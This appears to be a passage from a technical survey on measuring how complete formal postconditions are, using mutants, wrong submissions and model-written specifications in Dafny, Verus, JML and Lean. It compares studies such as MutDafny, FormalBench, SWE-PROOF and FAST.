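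| Change | Detected by the tests |
|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Precondition admits more inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition accepts more outputs | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition accepts fewer outputs | 0 of 72 |

The tests thus missed about a fifth of the weakened postconditions. They also missed some weakened preconditions because the invalid inputs violated several requirements at once. In one task, the tests did not detect that the requirement N > 0 had been deleted, because every invalid input also violated the requirement that N equals the length of the array.

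None of the 72 stricter postconditions failed a test, because the tests take their correct outputs from the reference program. Verus had accepted each stricter postcondition together with a program, so that program's outputs satisfy it, and the reference program presumably behaves the same way. If the reference program always returns [4, 5] for the shared-elements task, these tests cannot reveal a postcondition that wrongly forbids [5, 4]. Verus-SpecBench can catch such a mistake when a hack fails and the checker accepts an answer that differs from the official one.

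The reference specifications can also be weak. Wang and colleagues selected 61 that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. For example, the reference for finding the smallest element of an array did not require the result to be in the array. Eleven specifications generated by five models did require this, and all failed the comparison with the reference. Ten passed after the researchers repaired the reference. A weak reference also affects the test suite, because an output can be used as a wrong-output test only if the reference rejects it. Verus-SpecBench has no reference specifications and uses the Codeforces checker instead.

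Verus-SpecBench has about ten times as many wrong outputs per task, which should leave fewer gaps. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a few dozen tests of each kind would have exposed most of the failures they found, so more hacks of the same sort would add little. This calculation doesn't measure how many faults every hack misses, and the specifications aren't compared with a reference that could reveal those faults.

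Specifications that are hard to evaluate also affect the two sets of results differently. In Verus-SpecBench, a specification that describes the task exactly can still fail because it uses a feature that `exec_spec` doesn't support, such as an unbounded quantifier. Wang and colleagues never compile the specification, so they can include such quantifiers, but they depend on Verus finding a proof. They give each attempt 20 seconds and retry unfinished ones with more time. When they screen accepted specifications, they count cases that remain undecided as neither passed nor failed, but in their averages for each model and generation system, they count these cases as not passed. Adding worked examples to the prompt therefore improved those averages partly because Verus could check files that it couldn't check before.

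## What does it show if a verifier accepts a mutated program?

If a verifier accepts a deliberately altered program, it has proved that the altered program meets the specification for every allowed input. Either the change did not affect the program's behaviour, or the specification permits behaviour that its author did not intend. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the specification may rule out the new behaviour, or the proof may fail only because an old loop invariant does not fit the new code.

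Amaral and colleagues' tool, MutDafny, uses this procedure. MutDafny changes the program's body, leaves the specification alone and runs the Dafny verifier again. Unlike the method of Endres and colleagues, it needs no test inputs and works with postconditions that a computer cannot evaluate. The tool is for programmers who want to find gaps in a specification, so the surviving mutants are its most important result.

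### Forty kinds of change

Amaral and colleagues started from 147 mutation operators that existing tools apply to six other programming languages. They removed those that don't fit Dafny or never change a Dafny program's behaviour, and merged duplicates, which left 30. They derived ten more from real mistakes by searching the history of 112 public Dafny projects for changes described with words like "fix" or "correct", reading the 1,475 matches and reversing the repairs.

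The table shows three of the 40 operators, applied to a program for the shared-elements task.

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational operator replacement | exchanges one comparison for another | `i < a.Length` becomes `i != a.Length` |
| Statement deletion | removes a statement or a block | the `if` block disappears |
| Variable replacement (one of the ten new ones) | uses another variable of the same type | `InArray(b, a[i])` becomes `InArray(a, a[i])` |

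The last change makes the program return all distinct elements of `a`, even those not in `b`. GPT-4's postcondition forbids that, so Dafny rejects the mutant. MutDafny avoids some changes that Dafny would reject for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. For example, it never turns `+` into `/`, because Dafny would then require a proof that the divisor is not zero.

### Results on 794 programs

Most of the 794 test programs came from DafnyBench, a collection of public Dafny code. The rest came from two industrial projects, Amazon's encryption library and a model of the Ethereum virtual machine. MutDafny generated 118,458 mutants, each with one of four outcomes.

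| Outcome | Meaning | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | verification fails | 76,517 | 64.6% |
| Survived | verification succeeds | 30,459 | 25.7% |
| Invalid | the altered text is not a legal Dafny program | 10,996 | 9.3% |
| Timed out | no verdict within the time limit | 486 | 0.4% |

A program's score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number killed or surviving. The average score was 82%, and half of the programs scored between 76% and 96%. The totals in the table imply a lower figure, for reasons explained in a later section, "How do the counting rules change which postcondition counts as strong?"

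Nearly two thirds of the survivors were in code without a postcondition, which is unsurprising because Dafny treats a missing postcondition as `ensures true`. Such a survivor may still point to a gap in the specification of another method that calls the altered code. The other 11,035 survivors were in methods with a postcondition, but there were too many to inspect by hand.

### Five weak specifications

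Amaral and colleagues therefore picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions. This took one person eight hours. Of the 284, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained undecided. The other 77 revealed five weak specifications, each in a different program, and Dafny rejected all 77 after the researchers strengthened those specifications.

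One weak specification was for inserting a value into a binary search tree, a data structure that keeps its values in order. The postcondition requires the result to be a valid search tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that returns the old tree unchanged satisfies it. Another was for adding up the common divisors of two numbers. Its postcondition only requires the sum to exceed each common divisor. For 12 and 18, the common divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and their sum is 12, but the postcondition also accepts 7.

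The remaining three specifications were for the shared-elements task, a nearly identical intersection task, and the task of removing one array's elements from another. All three accept an empty list for every input. Language models wrote these three and the common-divisor specification for the study by Misu and colleagues. That study had already labelled the common-divisor specification weak, and earlier automatic checks had exposed the flaws in two of the others, so only the flaw in the intersection specification was new.

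The number of surviving mutants is a poor measure of how serious a gap is. The same flaw produced 12 survivors in the removal task, 11 in the intersection task and only 2 in the shared-elements task. Two survivors among many killed mutants would give a high score, even though the gap is just as large.

More than half of the inspected survivors were false alarms, because the mutation did not change the program's behaviour (see "Which wrong behaviours should a postcondition have to reject?"). Amaral and colleagues expect programmers to keep the work manageable by checking new code as they write it. MutDafny averaged 22 minutes per program, though half of the programs took between 2 and 13 minutes.

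### Kills caused by broken proofs

A kill can be a false alarm too, but in the specification's favour. A small example, which follows from Dafny's rules and does not come from any of the papers, shows how this happens. Suppose the body of the shared-elements method is as follows, with GPT-4's weak postcondition above it:

```
{
  result := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
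    invariant forall x :: x in result ==>
      (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
    invariant forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |result| ==>
      result[j] != result[k]
  {
    if InArray(b, a[i]) && a[i] !in result {
      result := result + [a[i]];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The loop goes through `a` and adds each element that also occurs in `b` and is not yet in the result. The upper limit in the first invariant, `i <= a.Length`, is harmless but unnecessary. `0 <= i` would be enough, because the loop condition already keeps `i` below `a.Length` whenever the program reads `a[i]`. The table shows the verdict Dafny should return for five mutants under each version of this invariant.

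| Change | Effect on the program | Can it return a result that the postcondition forbids? | With `0 <= i <= a.Length` | With `0 <= i` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `a[i] !in result` with `true` | repeats elements | yes | killed | killed |
| Delete the `if` block | always returns an empty list | no | survives | survives |
| Start with `i := 1` | ignores the first element of `a` | no | killed | survives |
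| Replace `<` with `!=` in the loop condition | none | no | survives | killed |
| Delete `i := i + 1` | never ends unless `a` is empty | no | killed | killed |

The mutant that starts at 1 can leave out a shared element, yet every result it returns satisfies GPT-4's postcondition. Dafny still rejects the mutant because if `a` is empty, `i` is 1 and the array's length is 0, so the invariant `i <= a.Length` is false before the loop begins. That invariant has nothing to do with the result. With the shorter invariant, Dafny accepts the mutant, which shows that the postcondition allows results with a shared element missing.

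Replacing `<` with `!=` does not change the program's behaviour, since `i` increases by one each time and stops at the array's length. With the shorter invariant, however, Dafny cannot rule out `i` passing the end of the array, so it cannot prove that reading `a[i]` is safe. The mutant then counts as killed even though it returns the right answer on every input.

The score is 0.6 under both versions, but the postcondition forbids results from only one of the five mutants. Replacing the postcondition with `ensures true` and keeping the invariants would not change any verdict in the table, because the invariants forbid repeated and foreign elements. The score therefore measures the postcondition and the invariants together. This fits the definition used by Amaral and colleagues, who count invariants as part of the specification, but it makes their 82% a poor estimate of how complete the postconditions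 are.

Someone could even raise the score without changing the postcondition. If a programmer keeps the weak shared-elements postcondition but adds the extra invariant that the repaired one needs, Dafny rejects the mutant that lacks the `if` block. The weak postcondition still accepts the empty list, so callers still cannot rely on getting all the shared elements.

Amaral and colleagues warn that some changes to loops easily make verification fail because Dafny can no longer prove that the loop ends. Otherwise, they treat a kill as evidence that the specification detected the fault. They don't divide the 76,517 kills by cause, so the number that come from broken proofs is unknown. If many do, the programs contain more gaps than the survivors reveal.

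Survivors can also mislead because Dafny programs often use the same helper function in the code and in the postcondition, so mutating the helper changes both. Suppose a mutation changes the definition of `InArray` from "some element equals x" to "some element is at most x". For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the program now returns [4, 5, 6], and GPT-4's postcondition accepts this result. With the original definition of `InArray`, the postcondition would have rejected it, since 6 is missing from the second array. The hand check probably avoided most such cases because it covered only methods with their own postconditions, and helper functions often have none.

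### Strengthening the specification instead

IronSpec, a tool from 2024, also looks for weak Dafny specifications, but one of its techniques changes the specification instead of the program. As Amaral and colleagues describe it, IronSpec strengthens the specification and runs the verifier. If the program still verifies, it satisfies more than the original specification required, and the programmer can consider adopting the stronger version. On 14 Dafny methods, this technique revealed two faults.

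For the shared-elements task, the ideal change would replace `==>` with `<==>`. But without the extra invariant, the proof would fail and the weakness would stay hidden. Missing invariants hide gaps whether a tool changes the code or the specification, and in both cases only a successful verification is conclusive.

After a change to the code, the programmer has to decide whether the new behaviour is wrong, whereas after a change to the specification, they have to decide whether the extra requirement is wanted. For example, the search method that Faria and colleagues studied would satisfy a postcondition that demands the first position, but adding that requirement would be a mistake because the comment allows any position.

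### Model-written specifications for Java

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) uses mutants to score specifications that language models wrote for Java programs. Its benchmark, FormalBench, contains 700 short programs. A model adds preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in JML to each program, and the verifier OpenJML checks them. The program is the standard of correctness, so the researchers first checked all 700 by hand against their English descriptions.

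For a specification g and a program r with the set of mutants P(r), the completeness rate is

CR(g, r) = |{p ∈ P(r) : V(g, p) ≠ ok}| / |P(r)|

where V(g, p) is the verifier's verdict on mutant p. The verdict can be "ok", "fail" or "unknown", and the formula counts both of the others as kills. Yet when OpenJML checks the original program, the study reports "unknown" separately from "fail", because the two often mean different things. Most unknown verdicts in the study arose because the specification gave the verifier too little information. A mutant may need more information than the original program did, and the specification then gets credit for a kill because it omits something.

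The study dates from early 2025. The table shows some of its results. The completeness rate apparently covers only specifications that OpenJML had verified for the original program.

| Model and prompt | Verified | Failed | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, guided steps | 16.6% | 56.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided steps | 15.4% | 51.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, guided steps | 15.0% | 57.7% | 86.4% |
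| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 10.6% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 6.9% | 75.8% | 62.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B, basic prompt | 0.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

CodeLlama has the highest completeness rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single program, because only 0.1% of its specifications for the 700 programs verified. When its prompt included two worked examples, 5.3% verified and the completeness rate fell to 60.3%. The rates for different models cover different programs, so they can't show which model writes the most complete specifications. They do suggest that getting a specification to verify was harder for these models than making it complete.

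Broken invariants probably matter less here than in MutDafny's results. For programs with loops, fewer than 10% of the specifications verified, so most verified specifications belong to simpler programs that need no invariants. The models repaired some failures when given an explanation of the error, which raised the share of verified specifications from 16% to about 20% without lowering the completeness rate.

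Le-Cong and colleagues also compared the rate with human judgement. Annotators classified 20 specifications as complete or incomplete, and for each pair of incomplete ones they chose the more complete. The rate agreed fairly well with the annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72). The eight complete specifications killed 91% of their mutants on average, but the twelve incomplete ones still killed 77%, so killing 80% or 90% of mutants does not show that a specification is complete.

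It is less clear why the complete specifications did not score 1. Le-Cong and colleagues had used a tool to filter out equivalent mutants, and when they inspected 232 of the remaining mutants, they found only three that were equivalent. Some surviving mutants may differ from the original program only on inputs that the precondition excludes. For example, one model's specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers requires both to be at least zero, although the program also works for negative numbers, so a mutant that goes wrong only on negative numbers would survive. The annotators may also have missed gaps in some of these specifications.

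### An 80% floor for benchmark specifications

The mutation score can also serve as an entry test. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write formal specifications for 500 real problems that users reported in Python projects, and for most of the Python tasks from a second collection with larger repairs. For each problem, they produced a reference implementation that mirrors the programmers' repair and a version that still contains the fault. The verifier must accept the reference implementation and reject the faulty version. They repeated this for three verification systems: Nagini, which checks Python; the proof assistant Lean; and Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean.

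The mutation check changes one operator at a time in the reference implementation. The verifier must reject at least 80% of these mutants, or the specification goes back for revision.

| System | Specifications | Mutants | Rejected | Survived | Specifications that killed every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagini | 664 | 8,973 | 8,713 | 177 | 552 |
| Velvet | 724 | 7,847 | 7,837 | 10 | 716 |
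| Lean | 745 | 8,637 | 8,613 | 24 | 728 |

The paper reports an overall rejection rate of 99.17%, excluding 83 Nagini mutants that neither were rejected nor survived. Nagini's specifications describe objects that change during a run, and Ma and colleagues attribute its larger number of survivors to parts of the code that these specifications do not constrain.

Specifications don't have to kill every mutant, because some should survive. A mutant may alter a value that the specification deliberately leaves open, and a specification that killed it would force programmers to write the answer in one particular way. A mutant can also survive because the system failed to find a refutation, which suggests that a failed proof alone did not always count as a kill.

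One of the 500 problems shows how a mutation can be harmless. The function finds the smallest rectangle around a set of points. Its postcondition requires all points to lie inside the rectangle and each side to touch a point. The code moves the left edge whenever a point's horizontal position is less than the edge's. If "less than" becomes "at most", the code sometimes assigns the edge the value it already has. The result stays the same, so no correct postcondition could reject this mutant.

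A floor of 80% is lenient, though. Each specification has about 12 mutants on average, so two can survive, and in the shared-elements task two survivors exposed a serious gap.

### Targeted wrong implementations

Ma and colleagues therefore rely more on 15,628 wrong implementations that language models wrote to attack particular specifications. These include the original faults and near misses that a weak postcondition might accept. The verifier must reject all of them and accept 7,854 correct implementations. Some of the correct ones use a different algorithm from the reference, so a specification can't pass by describing only one way to solve the problem.

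The rules for a kill are stricter than in the other studies. A rejection counts only if the verifier reports an error about the property that the wrong implementation violates. For Velvet and Lean, there must also be a concrete input on which the wrong implementation breaks the specification and the reference implementation does not. In the shared-elements example, the mutant that starts at 1 would not meet this second requirement, because no input makes it return something that GPT-4's postcondition forbids. Checking all the right and wrong implementations took 87 hours of computing time, compared with 8.4 hours for verifying the specifications.

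All 23,482 implementations got the required verdict. This shows that the final specifications withstand these attacks. It isn't evidence that the first drafts were good, because any failure sent the specification back for revision.

The study's evidence about specifications that models write without such help comes from a separate experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 received only the problem report and the project's code, and had to write both a specification and an implementation that verifies against it. Three language models then audited each specification, partly by running their own implementations through the verifier.

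| Result of the audit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Accepts a wrong implementation of a function it describes | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Leaves out functions or behaviour that the problem requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

The specifications were thus usually tight on the functions they covered but often left out functions they should have covered. A mutation check would miss most of these omissions because it changes only the code that the specification covers. A specification could reject every mutant of one function and omit another that also needs repair.

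These gaps seem to matter in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems without a specification, as judged by the projects' tests. When it wrote its own specification first, it solved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification system. With the benchmark's specification, it solved between 94.0% and 96.2%, although part of this gain came from learning which functions to change.

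### A shared misreading that mutants cannot reveal

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), two language models read the rules for admitting patients to a clinical trial. One turns the numerical rules, such as age limits, into a Dafny predicate. The other writes a method that decides whether a patient is eligible, and Dafny checks the method against the predicate. If the check succeeds, Maji mutates the logic derived from the predicate. Some mutants are always true or always false, and others have shifted limits or reversed comparisons. The specification passes only if Dafny rejects every mutant.

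With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the method met the predicate for 54 of 96 documents, and all 54 specifications passed the mutation check. But in an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text. In that version, Dafny accepted 50 of 52 methods at the first attempt and again rejected every mutant. If the list had given the minimum age as 16 instead of 18, both models would have used 16. Dafny would have accepted the method and rejected a mutant with a limit of 17, so the specification would have passed the mutation check despite having the wrong age.

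## Which wrong behaviours should a postcondition have to reject?

Ideally, a postcondition rejects every wrong output. A completeness score only estimates how often the postcondition rejects wrong outputs from one particular source, such as a mutation tool or a language model. Changing the source can change the score and even reverse the ranking of two postconditions.

A function that returns the absolute value of an integer x should return 3 for x = 3. The table shows how two correct but incomplete postconditions treat four wrong results.

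| Wrong result for x = 3 | `result >= 0` | `result * result == x * x` |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | rejects | accepts |
| 4 | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 0 | accepts | rejects |

If the source contains only sign errors, the only mutant is −3. The postcondition `result >= 0` rejects it and scores 1 of 1, while the other postcondition accepts it and scores 0 of 1. On the mixed set of four mutants, `result >= 0` scores 1 of 4 and the other postcondition scores 3 of 4. Joined with "and", the two postconditions describe the absolute value exactly.

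In general, suppose a source produces the wrong output o′ with probability D(o′). The score then estimates

Σ D(o′), summed over the wrong outputs o′ that the postcondition rejects.

More mutants from the same source make the estimate of a postcondition's score more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the score for a different source. For example, `result >= 0` scores w if a share w of the mutants return negative results, so whoever chooses the mixture can give it any score from 0 to 1.

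### Where the wrong behaviour comes from

The same thing happens with realistic sources. Suppose the function reads:

```
def absolute(x):
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    return x
```

Replacing `<` with each of the other five comparison operators gives five mutants. The one with `<=` behaves like the original, because −0 is 0. The other four return a negative number for some input, so `result >= 0` kills all four if the tests include 3 and −3. The same postcondition scores much lower under Lahiri's random changes to integer outputs. It averages 0.35 when the right result is 3 and scores 0 when the right result is above 10, as it did for the substring count.

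| Source | Errors it tends to contain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator changes | one slip in an otherwise right program | depends on how someone wrote the reference; few misreadings of the task |
| Bugs that a model writes on request | errors that look plausible to the model | may be too obvious |
| Random output changes | values close to the right one | no link to how programs actually fail |
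| Real wrong submissions | misreadings, forgotten special cases, faulty algorithms | available only for tasks that many people or models have attempted |
| Search for a program that slips through | whatever the specification fails to forbid | gives a list of gaps, not a typical rejection rate |

Earlier results already hinted at such differences. The model-written mutants of Zhang and Zhai, for example, exposed gaps that operator changes had missed.

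The best source of wrong behaviours depends on the purpose. For estimating how well a postcondition will guard against a code-writing model's mistakes, the natural choice is a collection of that model's failed attempts. An average over accidental errors is a poor guide when a programmer might deliberately hide a backdoor in behaviour the specification doesn't cover. In that case, it is more useful to search for wrong behaviours that the postcondition accepts.

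### The two assumptions behind small changes

Operator changes are the oldest of these sources. Their use in software testing rests on two assumptions. The first, often called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so most of their errors are small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch small errors will also catch most larger ones.

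Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined the coupling effect using about 230,000 mutants and 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared test suites that differed only in the test that exposes it. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants. Another 10% would need new or stronger mutation operators, and they saw the remaining 17% as an inherent limitation of mutation analysis. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), which reuses this classification, counts 63 faults in the last group.

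Just and colleagues also found that test suites that detect more mutants tend to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests run. Later work made this link look weaker. Larger test suites tend to detect more mutants and more real faults, so size alone can produce a correlation. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, compared the highest-scoring suites with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites detected significantly more faults, but the overall correlation between score and fault detection was weak. They concluded that mutants are a good guide for improving a test suite, which is a more modest claim than saying the score predicts how many real faults the suite will find.

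Deliberately planted faults can be harder or easier to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by mutation operators resembled real faults, whereas hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect. In the study by Endres and colleagues, the bugs that GPT-3.5 planted on purpose were easier to reject than the ones it introduced by accident.

All the evidence on coupling concerns test suites, and there is reason to expect less coupling with postconditions. A test usually compares the output with one exact value, so it fails on any deviation for that input. Two tests, one requiring 3 for the input 3 and one requiring 3 for the input −3, kill the four faulty comparison mutants above and also reject a program that returns x², which has a different kind of fault. The postcondition `result >= 0` kills the same four mutants but accepts programs that return x² or always return 0. The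 73% figure therefore can't simply be carried over from tests to postconditions.

### Wrong submissions and model-written variants together

One response is to mix sources, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does to evaluate a system that decides which model-written specifications to trust. For each task, the system constructs two artificial languages that require different structures for the same formula. A model writes specifications in both languages, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. The hope is that the model will seldom make the same mistake twice when it has to build the formula differently.

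For the EvalPlus exercises, GPT-5.5 wrote 779 mutants, each by adding a single bug to a reference solution. For 175 harder contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the researchers combined 1,618 real wrong submissions with 969 variants by GPT-5.5. The table shows the share of mutants killed when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the specifications. It counts only specifications that accepted every right output in the tests.

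| Specifications accepted | EvalPlus | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All that the solver could read | 77.8% | 42.8% |
| The largest group of equivalent ones | 91.3% | 55.6% |
| Those that agreed across the two languages | 98.9% | 88.7% |

The high figures in the last row come with low coverage. Across the three model settings in the study, the system accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the EvalPlus tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting for the largest group produced one for 73.3% and 48.8%. The tasks on which two versions agree are probably easier than average, which would also raise the kill rate.

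The lower scores on LiveCodeBench don't prove that real submissions are harder to reject, because the problems are also harder and Dai and colleagues don't report the two kinds of mutant separately. A pooled score of 78% could come from specifications that killed all 969 variants and 65% of the submissions, or from specifications that killed every submission and only 42% of the variants.

One exercise shows what a suitable mutant can reveal. The task is to return the largest position at which a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is none. Qwen3.6-Flash, another of the models, wrote 30 specifications for it. The most common version, which appeared eight times, allowed −1 for every list, and the correct version appeared only five times. A mutant whose loop stops one position too early returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the right answer is 1, and the most common version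 accepts this wrong answer. Even a large set of mutants would miss this flaw if none of them wrongly returned −1.

### Searching for a program that slips through

A tool can search for a suitable mutant rather than rely on chance to produce one. *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, by Ji and Xu, describes FAST, a tool based on fuzzing. A fuzzer tests a program with random inputs, keeps those that trigger something new and varies them further. FAST varies the program's code instead of its inputs, guided by the verifier's error messages.

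FAST starts from the verified program, makes a random change and runs the verifier. If the verifier accepts the mutant, the mutant is a survivor. If the verifier rejects the mutant, FAST keeps it for further changes when it has lost some of its parent's errors without gaining others, or when it triggers errors that no earlier mutant did. FAST prioritises mutants with few errors and few changes.

Ji and Xu applied this to s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol, which encrypts internet connections. The code has 6,772 places where a mutation is possible. In 72 hours, FAST found 348 survivors:

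- 327 came from one change at one place.
- 12 came from several attempts at the same place.
- 9 came from changes at more than one place.

One mutant with multiple changes alters a function that overwrites a block of memory with zeros. The original function first checks that the block is valid, and stops if it isn't. Changing the operator in this check makes the function stop every time, and swapping the two branches makes it stop when the block is valid. The verifier rejects each of these changes on its own. With both changes, the function never stops, so it overwrites the block without any effective check, and the verifier accepts it. The specification therefore rules out each small fault but not their combination, which should be rare according to the coupling effect.

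Survivors that need more than one change seem to be rare here, since 327 of the 348 needed only one. Ji and Xu tried every pair of places in a smaller program, the Diem Payment Network, and found nothing that single changes had not already revealed. They did not compare FAST with purely random mutation run for the same length of time. The case for a guided search over a random one therefore rests mainly on the 21 survivors that needed repeated or combined changes. A simpler tool could find even some of these. In one case, FAST replaced the operator `|=` first with `&=`, which failed, and then with `^=`, which survived. A tool that tried every replacement at every place would have found the same mutant.

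The share of programs that the verifier rejects during a FAST search is not a useful score, because FAST steers towards programs that the verifier accepts. Finding one harmful program that the verifier accepts proves that the specification has a gap, but finding none proves much less, because FAST can try only a tiny part of the possible programs.

### Mutants that change nothing

A mutant may also survive because its behaviour is correct. In the absolute-value function, the mutant with `<=` returns the right result for every integer, so no correct postcondition can reject it. If this equivalent mutant stays in the set of five, an exact postcondition scores 4 of 5, the same as `result >= 0`.

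FAST produced a less obvious case in the Diem Payment Network, which handles accounts in a digital currency. A function subtracts an amount from a tracked balance, or sets the balance to 0 if the amount is at least as large as the balance. The mutant changes "at least as large as" to "larger than". When the two are equal, the mutant does the subtraction and still gets 0.

No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant. The following function shows why:

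```
def f(n):
    if stops_within(Q, n):
        return 0
    return 0
```

Here Q is any fixed program, and `stops_within` runs it for at most n steps and reports whether it finished. The function f always returns 0. Changing the first 0 to 1 produces a mutant. If Q never finishes, the mutant also returns 0 for every n, so it is equivalent to f. If Q finishes after 5,000 steps, the mutant returns 1 for n = 5,000. A tool that could always decide whether a mutant is equivalent could therefore decide whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so detecting equivalent mutants is undecidable in general.

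Many cases are still easy. If a compiler turns the original and the mutant into identical machine code, they are equivalent, and a verifier can sometimes prove equivalence as well. When both methods fail, a person has to judge whether the two are equivalent.

Most of the Python and Java studies largely avoid the problem by keeping only mutants that fail a test, and Dai and colleagues require an output that differs from the reference. But these rules also remove faulty programs, possibly the subtle ones, whose errors appear only on untested inputs.

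How often equivalent mutants occur also depends on the source. Ji and Xu expected them to be extremely rare and confirmed only one among the 16 survivors from the Diem program. Amaral and colleagues checked a sample of MutDafny survivors by hand and found that more than half were equivalent. The two tools use different operators and work on different languages, so it isn't safe to assume either rate for a third tool.

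### Tasks with several right answers

A mutant can differ from the reference and still be correct. For example, if the reference returns the shared elements as [4, 5], a mutant that returns [5, 4] is also correct. Suppose three mutants return [4], [6] and [5, 4]. The repaired postcondition rejects [4] and [6] and rightly accepts [5, 4], so it scores 2 of 3. Adding a requirement that the elements keep the order of the first array would raise the score to 3 of 3 but make the postcondition incorrect.

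The correctness check cannot catch the stricter postcondition if it uses the same reference, because that postcondition accepts [4, 5]. In the notation of the first section, V is the set of valid outputs and M is the set of supposed mutants. A correct postcondition can reject only the part of M outside V, so its score is at most |M \ V| / |M|. A postcondition that scores higher must reject a valid output.

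| Remedy | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | a separate program decides whether an output is valid | someone must write a reliable checker for every task |
| Comparison up to order | the benchmark sorts both lists before comparing them | errors of order, and all other kinds of freedom |
| List of alternatives | the test names every valid output | tasks with many valid outputs |
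| Deterministic tasks only | the benchmark drops tasks with several right answers | evidence about whether postconditions leave enough freedom |

A checker is the most general remedy, and Agarwal and colleagues could use one because Codeforces needs checkers to judge contestants. Elsewhere, this remedy is nearly circular, because a checker that accepts exactly the valid outputs is itself a correct and complete postcondition in executable form. Whoever can write one has already solved the benchmark's problem. A mistake in the checker would also corrupt both parts of the evaluation, since the checker determines which outputs a postcondition should accept and which it should reject.

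Ignoring order when comparing outputs takes little effort and would fix the shared-elements task. In the duplicate-removal exercise, however, it would treat [4, 3, 1] as equal to [1, 3, 4], although the description requires the original order. Someone therefore has to decide for each task whether order matters. The comparison must also count repetitions, because comparing the outputs as sets would accept [4, 4, 5] as a right answer for the shared elements. Ignoring order doesn't help with tasks that allow several right answers for other reasons, such as a search that may return any position where a value occurs.

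For such a search, Faria and colleagues list the valid positions in the test. This is practical for two positions, but not for the 3,628,800 valid arrangements of ten shared elements that can appear in any order.

Restricting a benchmark to deterministic tasks makes the scores easy to interpret, since every output that differs from the reference is wrong. But it also removes the tasks on which a postcondition can be too strict because it copies one program's behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model makes that mistake. For example, "the result equals what this program returns" is a perfect postcondition for a deterministic task if the program is right, but for the shared-elements task it would reject other correct outputs.

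### Intended freedom or a gap?

When a specification accepts a program that behaves differently from the original, the user may have left that choice open, or the specification may be missing a requirement. The verifier reports success in both cases, so Ji and Xu use the program's test suite to distinguish them. In many projects, different people write the code, the specification and the tests from the same requirements, so all three are unlikely to contain the same omission.

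| Verifier | Tests | Do the tests cover the change? | Interpretation in FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | fail | yes | unintended gap |
| accepts | pass | yes | intended freedom |
| accepts | pass | no | undecided, a person must look |
| rejects | pass | yes or no | the tests may be incomplete |
| rejects | fail | yes | expected result for a faulty program |

As with MutDafny, a mutant may be rejected only because a loop invariant is unsuitable. Ji and Xu acknowledge that the postcondition may therefore have a gap even when a mutant that fails the tests is rejected.

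The clearest gap concerned the transaction numbers in the Diem program. Each account has a number that should increase by one after every transaction. FAST changed the 1 to 0, so the number stayed the same, but the verifier still accepted the code. An ordinary test caught the change because it compared the number before and after. The omission was serious because an attacker could have resubmitted an old transaction. Adding one `ensures` clause closed the gap.

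s2n has an example of intended freedom. One mutant sets the flag it is supposed to set, but also sets a flag that marks the connection as negotiated. The specification explicitly allows this second flag to be on or off, and the mutant passes the tests. A postcondition that killed this mutant would be stricter than intended.

The referee settled 10 of the 16 cases in the Diem program, eight as gaps and two as intended freedom. A person had to examine the other six, which were five gaps and the equivalent mutant. For s2n, Ji and Xu examined 22 of the 348 survivors, and the tests settled 16 of them. They prioritised survivors that failed tests, so the tests would probably settle a smaller proportion of all 348.

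The method works only if the tests accept every valid answer. A test that requires exactly [4, 5] for the shared elements fails on [5, 4], and FAST would then report the intended freedom in ordering as a gap. Tests that only record the current program's output are especially likely to cause this mistake. The search test by Faria and colleagues avoids it by listing the alternative answers.

Sometimes the requirements don't settle whether a behaviour is wrong. Dai and colleagues describe an exercise in checking whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The rotations of "abc" are "abc", "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't specify the result when the word to be rotated is empty. The reference program returns true in that case, so a program that returns false counts as a mutant.

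In an ordinary specification language, 13 of Qwen3.6-Flash's 22 valid specifications required true for the empty word and only two required false. In one of the artificial languages, eight of ten required false, while in the other all ten required true. This disagreement can alert the user to the case, but it doesn't show which answer is right. A postcondition that allows both answers has a gap only if the user cares which one the program returns.

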